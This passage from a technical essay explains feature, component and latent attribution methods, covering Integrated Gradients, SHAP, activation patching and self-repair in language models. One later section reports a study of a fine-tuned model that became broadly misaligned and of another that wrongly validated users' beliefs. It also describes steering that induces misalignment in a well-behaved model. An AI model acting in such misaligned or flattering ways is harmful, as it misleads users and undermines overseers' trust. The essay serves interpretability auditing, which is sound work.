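where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only input and the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Researchers call this *saturation*. The gradient is right that a small change to $x$ would do nothing, but it is a poor guide to what produced the 1.

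*Occlusion* replaces one feature with its baseline value and reruns the model, so the score is the leave-one-out effect. In the example it is $f(2)-f(0)=1$. The method requires one run per feature, and the scores depend on what the auditor counts as a feature. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores concentrated on the main subject only if the squares were large, probably because neighbouring pixels also show most of what a small square hides.

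A *counterfactual explanation* works backwards from an output that somebody would have preferred. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement of this kind: the model gave score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and it would have given $p'$ if they had had certain other values and everything else had stayed the same. To find one, they search for the input $x'$ that minimises

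$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x'),$$

where $y'$ is the preferred output and $d$ is the distance from the actual input. They raise $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target. In the saturation example, with a target of 0.5, the answer is $x'=0.5$, a decrease of 1.5. The search can change several features at once, so unlike occlusion it can discover that a refused applicant has to both borrow less and earn more.

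Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then looked for counterfactuals, small changes to a student's inputs that would have produced an average prediction. One white student, whose prediction was slightly above average, would have needed an exam score of 34 instead of 39. One Black student, whose prediction was well below average, would have needed a score of 33.5 instead of 28, and to be white. The second counterfactual is good evidence that the prediction depended on race, but none of the white students' counterfactuals, from the same network, included a change of race. A counterfactual gives only one small change that would alter the output, so an auditor can't conclude that the model ignores the inputs it leaves unchanged.

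The choice of $d$ determines which changes count as small. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance, the same Black student needed a grade-point average of 5.3, far outside the normal range, and hardly any change in the exam score. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an unrealistic change in them added little to the distance. Dividing each change by the feature's typical spread in the data fixed this.

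### Dividing the output

*Gradient × input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. By Euler's theorem, these products add up to the output if $f$ is homogeneous of degree 1. A ReLU network has this property if it contains no additive constants, but most networks contain them. In the saturation example, the product is $2\times 0=0$, so the feature's attribution is still zero.

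For *Integrated Gradients*, the Aumann–Shapley method that Sundararajan and colleagues adapted to neural networks, the formula is

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The slope of the saturating function is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole output. The method satisfies completeness for any network. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

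SHAP applies the Shapley formula with features as the factors, and usually uses the average output over a dataset as its baseline. A single feature can be added in only one order, so with a baseline of 0 its share is again 1.

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) use the function $\sin X_1+\cos X_2$ at the point (0, 0) to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. The derivatives with respect to $X_1$ and $X_2$ are $\cos 0=1$ and $-\sin 0=0$, so the output is sensitive to $X_1$ but not to $X_2$. Yet the output is 0 + 1 = 1, with the 1 coming from the cosine term, so $X_2$ seems to contribute everything.

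The second answer relies on an unstated baseline. The function is additive, so $X_2$ has a share of 1 only if the cosine is 0 at the baseline, for example at $X_2=\pi/2$. If the baseline is $X_2=\pi$, the share is 2. If the baseline is (0, 0), the blank input that many people would choose by default, the output does not differ from the baseline output and both shares are 0.

The same thing can happen in a real network. Mamalakis and colleagues trained one to judge whether circular or square frames cover more of an image, with frame pixels coded as 1 and the background as 0. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network to compensate, so its outputs stayed the same. Gradient × input now gave the frames no importance, because their pixels were now 0.

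For both functions so far, removing a feature gives the same answer as its share, because the features don't interact. An example where they interact is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which Sundararajan and colleagues use with the input (1, 3). The last column below is for this function.

| | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at 2 | $\sin X_1+\cos X_2$ at (0, 0) | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | (0, π/2) | (0, 0) |
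| Gap to explain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Setting either input of the minimum to 0 takes the output to 0, so occlusion gives each input a score of 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues think the choice between this and the equal Shapley split is somewhat subjective. Both divisions are legitimate, but an auditor who took the 0 to mean that $x_2$ was irrelevant would wrongly expect the output to stay the same when $x_2$ is removed.

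Integrated Gradients has its own saturation problem, because the output may barely change along most of the path. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) examine one image where the output rises almost entirely in the first fifth of the path, and they find that the gradients from the rest are mostly noise. They weight each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point, which gives cleaner heatmaps and better results when they delete or insert the top-scoring pixels. They also state that the method keeps completeness, but on the saturating function their formula gives a total attribution of 2 for an output difference of 1, so the scores are better for ranking pixels than for dividing up an output.

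Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements leave less choice than the number of methods suggests. They consider any method that is complete against a fixed baseline, gives 0 to features the model ignores, scores a sum of models by adding their scores, and changes its scores only slightly when the model changes slightly. They prove that, for a smooth model, the method's scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder no larger than $LdM/2$. Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L$ is how much the scores change when the model changes. For a linear model, $M$ is 0, so all such methods agree.

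The bound is loose for curved models. For $x^2$ at $x=1$ with a baseline of 0, every complete method gives 1 and gradient × input gives 2, a difference of 1, while the bound is 2. With thousands of features the bound could be far larger, so the theorem seems informative mainly about models that are already close to linear.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prefer to give up completeness, whose merits are disputed, and build scores by choosing how to weight the possible inputs. In their simplest version, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others range evenly from 0 to 1. If the model simply returns $x_1$, and $x_1$ is 1, then $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 1/2, even though the model ignores $x_2$. An auditor would have to subtract the model's overall average output, 1/2, from both scores before reading either as a contribution.

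### Adding up scores for a group of features

People often add scores together, for instance to say that five words account for most of a verdict. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test for such sums. A method satisfies *Sensitivity-n* if, for every group of $n$ features, the scores add up to the drop in output when all $n$ are removed. Occlusion satisfies it by definition when $n$ is 1. When $n$ is the total number of features, the test is the same as completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies.

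The minimum function illustrates why the methods they compared can't all pass for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. For $n=1$ the two scores would have to be 1 and 1, but for $n=2$ they would have to add up to 1, and no single score per feature can meet both conditions. Some of the methods don't need full linearity. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients also pass for every $n$ on additive functions, such as the sine and cosine example. Gradient × input fails on that example because both of its scores are 0 while the gap is 1.

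In real models, the attribution scores for a group of features usually don't add up exactly to the drop in output when the group is removed. To measure the mismatch, Ancona and colleagues drew a hundred random groups of features of each size and checked how well the summed scores correlated with the actual drop. For occlusion, the correlation was perfect for single features and fell steadily as the groups grew, so they recommend Integrated Gradients for effects that involve many features together. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, every method did almost equally well because each word contributed nearly independently of the others.

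One example is a network that recognises a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of the digit, but occlusion did not. Deleting pixels in order of their occlusion scores reduced the output faster at first, but after about twenty pixels, deleting them in order of their Integrated Gradients scores reduced it more. The middle may well have mattered as a whole even though no single pixel in it mattered much.

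Ancona and colleagues classify the methods differently. They call both occlusion and Integrated Gradients "global" because both measure from a baseline, and they call only plain derivatives "local". Readers can't tell from either label whether a score is a removal effect or a share.

### What shares can't tell an auditor about nearby inputs

An auditor who knows only that a feature has a large positive share may not be able to tell whether raising the feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, inferring this from the share can be no better than a guess.

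The idea needs only one feature. Let the input be $x=1$ and the baseline 0, and consider three models:

- $f(x)=x$, which is rising at 1;
- $f(x)=\min(2x,1)$, which is flat at 1;
- $f(x)=\min(3x,\,2-x)$, which is falling at 1.

All three output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a share of 1 in each. Completeness ties the share to the model's output at these two distant points. The output can vary in any way near one of them, as long as it changes enough in between to reach the required value at the other.

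The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature terms, each feature's score depends only on its own term. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify. The auditor uses only the scores to decide between two hypotheses about how the output varies with one feature close to the actual input. Under any decision rule, the guaranteed rate of correctly accepting the first hypothesis and the guaranteed rate of correctly detecting the second add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

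The first assumption is that the baseline puts some weight on values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question, which it nearly always does. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in either of the two ways within the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

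Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A Shapley value of zero does not support that conclusion. The gradient, by contrast, perfectly distinguishes a model that reacts to a sufficiently small change from one that doesn't, but it can fail for larger changes.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so the theorem does not show that the shares for a particular trained network are misleading. Training might tend to produce networks whose shares are informative. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved individual features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and compared the changes in output with the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients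 did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method worked on the images. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel, so the results for the tables are stronger evidence.

Their remedy is to run the model on many nearby inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, and the auditor wants to know if moving it by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$. With $n$ random trials, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

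$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n,$$

with no false alarms. For $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 trials to reach 90%. An auditor with a specific question about one feature can therefore get a reliable answer cheaply, while a search across all combinations soon becomes impractical.

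### Filling in missing features

The marginal version of SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Researchers call this version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data".

Suppose a lending model approves everyone from one postcode and refuses everyone from another. It does not use ethnicity, a protected attribute, but postcode is a proxy for it. Half the applicants live in each postcode and half belong to each of two ethnic groups, but 90% of the first group live in the approved postcode, compared with 10% of the second. Consider an approved applicant from the first group. The model's output for this applicant is 1 and the average approval rate is 0.5, so the gap to explain is 0.5.

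| | Postcode | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, against the other postcode or group | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share, filling in independently | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley share, filling in conditionally | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Knowing the applicant's ethnicity leaves the expected approval rate at 0.5 with independent filling but raises it to 0.9 with conditional filling. With conditional filling, ethnicity therefore gets a credit of 0.4 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 0.2.

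The conditional share of 0.2 would mislead an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses, since changing the ethnicity on the form wouldn't change the decision. But if the auditor suspects that the lender's decisions follow ethnic lines, the independent share of 0 is falsely reassuring. The conditional share reveals the association, though comparing approval rates between the groups would reveal it more directly. Both methods require data on ethnicity, which the lender may have deleted because the model doesn't use it.

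Independent filling can also produce combinations that never occur, such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight. The shares then depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

Conditional filling ignores the direction of cause and effect. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) lets the user supply a graph of which features cause which, and routes the path from baseline to input along it. A feature gets credit for its direct effect on the output and for its effect through the features it influences. For example, a model might return $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ completely determines $x_2$, both are 1, and both average 0. Conditional Shapley values give each feature 1. Causal Shapley values, which use the same kind of graph, give 1.5 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$. Causal Integrated Gradients gives 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

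This suits biologists who want to find the genes at the top of a chain of regulation. On data from blood cells exposed to interferon, the method ranked the regulators that responded to interferon higher than ordinary Integrated Gradients did. In a robustness test, removing or reversing arrows in the graph hurt the results, but adding false arrows did little harm. A safety auditor should be more careful with the method, because it gives $x_2$ a share of 0 in the example even though the model uses $x_2$ and resetting it alone would halve the output. Michiels and colleagues say that the method is not meant for debugging a model.

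### Prompt tokens as features

A language model reads text as *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one. A token cannot be changed slightly, so gradient methods work on its *embedding*, the list of numbers the model converts it into. The auditor adds up the scores of these numbers to get one score for the token. The gradient describes the effect of a small change to the embedding, but the changed embedding matches no token that a user could type.

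For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. The path from this baseline to the real prompt passes through points that correspond to no word, so the shares depend on how the model handles inputs that never occurred in training. They advise checking that the output at the baseline is near zero. For a language model, that would mean checking that the response in question has a probability near zero when the embeddings are all zeros.

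Occlusion avoids artificial embeddings, but it is unclear what turning a token "off" should mean. Deleting a token shifts all the later ones and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it with a filler keeps the positions, but the filler may have its own effect. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes continuous features, though they say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. A token has tens of thousands of possible values, but it is less clear which words count as nearby.

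Redundancy and joint necessity often occur together in prompts. Suppose a prompt contains a command twice, and each copy needs both of its two tokens to work. Deleting one token, or even one whole copy, changes nothing because the other copy is intact. Each of the four tokens has a Shapley share of 1/4, which doesn't reveal that the auditor must break both copies to stop the behaviour. Scoring sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens makes the search for such combinations manageable, since ten paragraphs have only 1,024 combinations and the auditor can try them all. The SHAP software can also group features before it divides the credit.

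The auditor must also choose a single number to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular command. The model's earlier output can hide the prompt's effect on this number, because a language model generates one token at a time and each token depends on the text already generated. If the model has just written that it will delete the log file, that sentence is part of the input to the next step. Removing the user's order while leaving the sentence in place may barely change the log-probability of the deletion command, even if the order prompted the sentence. To measure the order's full effect, the auditor has to edit the prompt and let the model generate its whole response again.

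## Attributing an output to parts of the network

Editing a prompt and regenerating the response shows which words mattered, but not what the network did with them. An auditor who can see inside the model can treat its parts as the factors instead. A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP*, a block of artificial neurons that processes each token separately. Each component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

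*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how the language model GPT-2 small predicts the next word after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper identifies 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this prediction. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and a few *name movers* in the late layers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

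### What a component adds, and what happens without it

Because the components all add to one stream, the score for "Mary" is a sum:

$$\text{logit}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j c_j\cdot w.$$

Here $c_j$ is the output of component $j$ at the last token, $w$ is the direction in the stream that raises the score for "Mary", and $\sigma$ is a scaling factor that the model applies at the end. *Direct logit attribution* gives each component its own term. The terms add up to the score, so the method satisfies completeness against a baseline in which no component adds anything. If we hold $\sigma$ fixed, the function is additive, so we don't have to choose between rival ways of dividing it.

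But the division covers only the last step. The heads that turn attention away from "John" affect the output through the name movers, and direct logit attribution does not count that effect.

*Ablation* replaces a component's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average, and reruns the rest of the network. The later components now have a different stream as input, so their outputs can change too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use three terms from causal analysis to keep these measurements apart:

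- The *direct effect* is the change in the score when one component's output changes and every other component's output stays as it was.
- The *indirect effect* is the change when the component keeps its output but the later components respond as if it had changed.
- The *total effect* is the change when the component's output changes and everything after it responds.

Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct effect on the score, and ablation measures its total effect. Despite its name, the total effect is a marginal attribution, because it measures how the score changes when one component is left out. The total effects of all the components need not add up to the score, so they are not a total attribution.

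The condition "all else stayed as it was" is clear enough for input features but ambiguous for components. It can mean that the other components' outputs stayed the same, which gives the direct effect, or that only the prompt and the weights did, which gives the total effect. An auditor considering disabling a head needs the total effect, because the outputs of later layers will also change when the model runs without it.

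### When later layers make up for the loss

McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer usually did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt whatever later layers build on that layer's output. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named person plays. For each prompt, they measured how much every layer added directly to the score of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced one layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured all the layers again.

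In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct contribution of attention layer 20, a response called the Hydra effect. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also helped restore it by lowering it less once the ablated attention layer no longer raised it. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in the size of the response.

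Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so $\sigma$ falls and the other terms in the sum count for more. By a rough measure, this rescaling alone compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

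The two responses that McGrath and colleagues found have different implications for an auditor. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Direct logit attribution gives the early component 1, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. The ablation effect is the better measure of what the component achieves in a normal run, and the direct contribution overstates it. With a true backup, the direct contribution is the better measure. The component supplies the whole amount in a normal run, and the ablation effect is small only because something else replaces it. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by looking at the later component before the ablation, since it is already subtracting in the first case and doing nothing in the second.

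This kind of subtraction seems to be common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. The terms in a direct logit attribution still add up to the logit, but a large positive term may come with a negative one that exists only because of it.

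### Patching in both directions

*Activation patching* replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. It needs a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt, usually very similar, that doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions of copying test different things. *Noising* puts the corrupted output into the clean run, a removal test that shows whether the component is necessary. *Denoising* puts the clean output into the corrupted run, an addition test that shows whether the component is sufficient.

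A component counts as sufficient here if restoring its output brings back the model's answer, even if that output depends on other components. In one example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head combines the two words, and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, but that output already reflects what the head computed, so the test doesn't show that the neuron could have produced the answer without the head.

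Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has *backup name movers*, attention heads that copy the name to the output only if the regular name movers are missing. A simplified example shows how far the measurements can differ. In the clean run, head A adds 4 to the score for "Mary" and its backup, head B, adds nothing. If A's output is missing, B adds 3. In the corrupted run, which has unrelated names, neither head adds anything.

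| | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution in the clean run | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Drop when we corrupt the head in the clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rise when we restore the head in the corrupted run | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley share | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

For the last row, removing a head means overwriting its output with the corrupted one. The score is 0 with both heads removed, 4 with only A present, 3 with only B present and 4 with both present. A raises the score by 4 if it is restored first and by 1 if it is restored second, for an average of 2.5. B raises it by 3 if restored first and by 0 if restored second, for an average of 1.5.

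Head B scores zero on the first three measurements, yet an auditor who wants to remove the behaviour has to disable it along with A. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating a backup head as one input to an OR gate, where either input is enough, and note that denoising finds both inputs to such a gate. That works if both heads are active in the clean run. A backup that is inactive in the clean run has no useful output to copy, so denoising misses it too. To find it, the auditor has to ablate A first and then look for heads whose contribution has grown.

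This case has the same structure as the shooting and the poison, with A as the bullet and B as the poison that never took effect. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acted or the circuits that would have compensated, and they suggest using Halpern's work on causation to answer. The 2005 definition would make A a cause and B not, as long as a score of 3 or 4 is enough to produce "Mary". If we keep B inactive, as it actually was, removing A takes the score to 0. B matters only if we suppose A is removed, and returning B's output to its actual value then removes the name. Direct logit attribution also credits A and not B, while the Shapley value gives B credit even though it contributed nothing to the actual output.

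Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections inside a network by comparing the results of noising and denoising. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, where all the inputs are necessary. Those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find make additive contributions. The team checked this in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did very little damage, and for additive connections, removing two did clearly more than removing one. The OR gates nearly always joined heads that do the same job.

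Most methods for finding circuits use noising alone. If such a method removes connections one by one, it will drop the first of a redundant pair and keep the second, so the result depends on the order of the search. Two auditors could therefore report different circuits for the same behaviour, both real but incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers the evidence for a circuit strong only if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effects carry over to new examples.

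### What to put in a component's place

The replacement value is the baseline, and it matters as much here as it does for input features. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the ones that deal with the language. Neither patch will locate a component that does the same thing on the original prompt and the one it is patched from, even if that component is essential.

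Ablation can also do more than remove a component's information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish *deletion*, where the model loses that information, from *spoofing*, where the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. Zero, for instance, may be a value that the component never produces. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that harms performance least on average across the task.

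On the Mary and John task, this *optimal ablation* did, for the median component, only 11.1% as much damage as replacing the output with zeros, 33.0% as much as using the component's average output, and 17.7% as much as using its output on another random prompt. Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing. If they are right, most of the damage that the usual ablations measure in a typical component is an effect of the replacement. Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of self-repair, because the least harmful constant might also be the one that best sets off a backup.

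### Estimating the effect of a patch

Patching needs a separate run for each component, and a large model has too many. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in a 70-billion-parameter model. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $M$ is the score, $c$ the component's output and $c'$ the replacement, the estimate is

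$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_c M\cdot(c'-c),$$

the slope at the actual output multiplied by the size of the change. It is a first-order estimate of a leave-one-out effect, and it is exact only if the score changes in a straight line between the two values.

Attribution patching is unreliable under saturation, as the gradient was for input features. If a head puts almost all its attention on one token, the estimate is close to zero even if the full patch would move the attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

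Gradient-based attribution can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. One missed component had a direct effect 5.35 times as large as its total effect. Suppose the direct effect is 5.35 and the indirect effect is −4.35, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 20% too large in magnitude, the estimated total falls to 0.13, and the component drops far down the ranking.

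Backup heads can also make attribution patching inaccurate. In the two-head example, the true effect of corrupting A is 1. If B's output rises steadily as A's falls, the slope includes B's response and the estimate is also 1. But if B stays silent until A's output has almost disappeared, the slope at the clean run doesn't include B's response, and attribution patching estimates A's effect as 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026) confirm in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds, and hardly at all from the curvature of the patched component. They tested fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, a head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by actual patching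 but 27th by the estimate.

Their correction adds a term for how the slope changes along the patch, which moved that head up to 12th. In one combination, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting the patch into five steps brought it down to 18%. Attribution patching seems good enough for drawing up a shortlist if the auditor then patches the shortlisted components directly. Components wrongly left off the list are harder to deal with. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to bound how large the missed effects could be.

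Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, tested how well complete shares predict removal effects inside a network. They trained a small module to edit a model's activations so that the model would behave as if a suggestion were present in the prompt, or absent from it. They used Integrated Gradients to divide the module's success among its edits to individual tokens, then removed edits one at a time. The median rank correlation between an edit's share and the effect of removing it was 0.58 in one model and 0.68 in another. Each correlation covered ten edits, five chosen for their large shares and five at random, which probably raised the correlations. Using an edit's size instead of its share gave 0.36 and 0.53. These results suggest that shares are a useful guide to removal effects but can't replace measuring them.

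### Learned features and misaligned completions

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features that don't correspond to individual neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large collection. Each direction is called a *latent*, and many have a recognisable meaning.

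OpenAI researchers used latents to investigate misaligned behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, started with a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become misaligned more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of completions, one misaligned and one aligned, from the same prompts. For each latent they calculated

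$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the activation at a token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the latent's direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the completion. The result estimates how much less likely the completion would become if the latent went back to its average level. They averaged it over the prompt, subtracted the figure for the aligned completion from the figure for the misaligned one, and kept the hundred latents with the largest differences.

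This is attribution patching with an average as the replacement value. Dupre la Tour and Mossing contrast it with the plain gradient, which picks out latents that could push the model towards a completion whether or not they were active. They say attribution is better for finding the latents that "actually caused" the completion. Attribution does require the latent to have been active, but it still estimates a leave-one-out effect, so a latent with a backup could get a low score. They acknowledge that the estimate is poor where the response has levelled off.

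They then tested the hundred latents by *steering*, which means adding or suppressing a latent's direction while the model writes. Suppressing many of them made the misaligned model less misaligned, and adding many of them made a separate, well-behaved model misaligned. On average, the effects were larger than for a hundred latents chosen because their activity differed most between the two models. A second study, using 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, found similar results. The same latent, associated with outrage and extreme rhetoric, ranked first in both studies. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any latent they tested.

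So steering confirmed that many of the attributed latents can change the behaviour. Suppression, which tests the effect of removing a latent, is more relevant to explaining the original model than addition, which shows what a latent can do in a different model. Both tests used newly generated completions, so they support claims about the behaviour in general more than claims about any particular completion. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs extreme amplification because the next layer reverses part of what steering adds. A latent that changes the behaviour only at such strengths may have had little effect at its normal level.

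### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is an attempt to trace the steps between the prompt and the output. In the common version, researchers replace the model's MLP layers with a substitute built from learned features. They draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it feeds, weighted by its contribution. They also freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their actual values, so that the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its input. This extends direct logit attribution backwards through the network and has the same limitation. The graph shows what each feature contributed in this run, but not how the frozen parts would respond if the feature were missing, or why a head attended where it did.

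The substitute never reproduces the original layers perfectly. The difference goes into *error nodes*, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. With these included, the contributions add up to the full score however poor the substitute is. If features supply 6 points of a score of 10 and error nodes supply 4, the graph is formally complete, but 40% of the score is unexplained. The error is also likely to matter more in a long chain, because a route can't be traced back past an error node. An auditor should therefore ask for the error share on the prompt in question before relying on the graph.

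Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that the faithfulness of activation-based methods is not yet fully satisfactory. They instead split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces and drew attribution graphs between the pieces. Here too, the pieces leave a remainder, which goes into leftover components so that everything adds up exactly to the original weights. Training pushes these leftover components towards zero.

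Their test for whether a piece is unimportant is much stricter than single ablation. Removing any combination of the unimportant pieces should leave the output unchanged, even if an optimiser has picked the combination to do as much damage as possible. Removing them all together isn't enough, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, while removing either one alone changes the score by 5. Backups are the reverse case, since removing one piece changes nothing while the other can take over, but removing both changes the output. Testing combinations catches both problems, though so far only in a model that is tiny by current standards.

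### Shapley values for network units

Shapley values also take combinations into account. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, disable many combinations of units and calculate each unit's average contribution to every part of the output, such as each pixel of a generated image. They applied the method to networks from small ones to the language model Mixtral-8x7B, where it identified blocks that specialise in particular languages. They also found that regularisation, a common way of constraining a network during training, concentrates contributions in a few hubs.

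The average is attractive to an auditor because it gives a silent backup a positive share, as it did for head B. But it includes many cases in which a large part of the network is missing, and spoofing is likely to be worst in those cases. An exact calculation is also infeasible even for GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Those heads form only 10,296 pairs, though, so ablating every pair on a prompt is feasible. This would expose a head with a single backup and show which two heads to disable.

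## What influence functions and Data Shapley ask about training data

Ablation can find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, but those parts got their weights from training. An auditor who wants to know why the model learned the behaviour has to treat the training examples as the factors. The output is still the finished model's behaviour, such as the probability it gives to a certain answer. Removing a factor means deleting an example and training again, which can take as much computation as the original training. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for ways to estimate the result without retraining.

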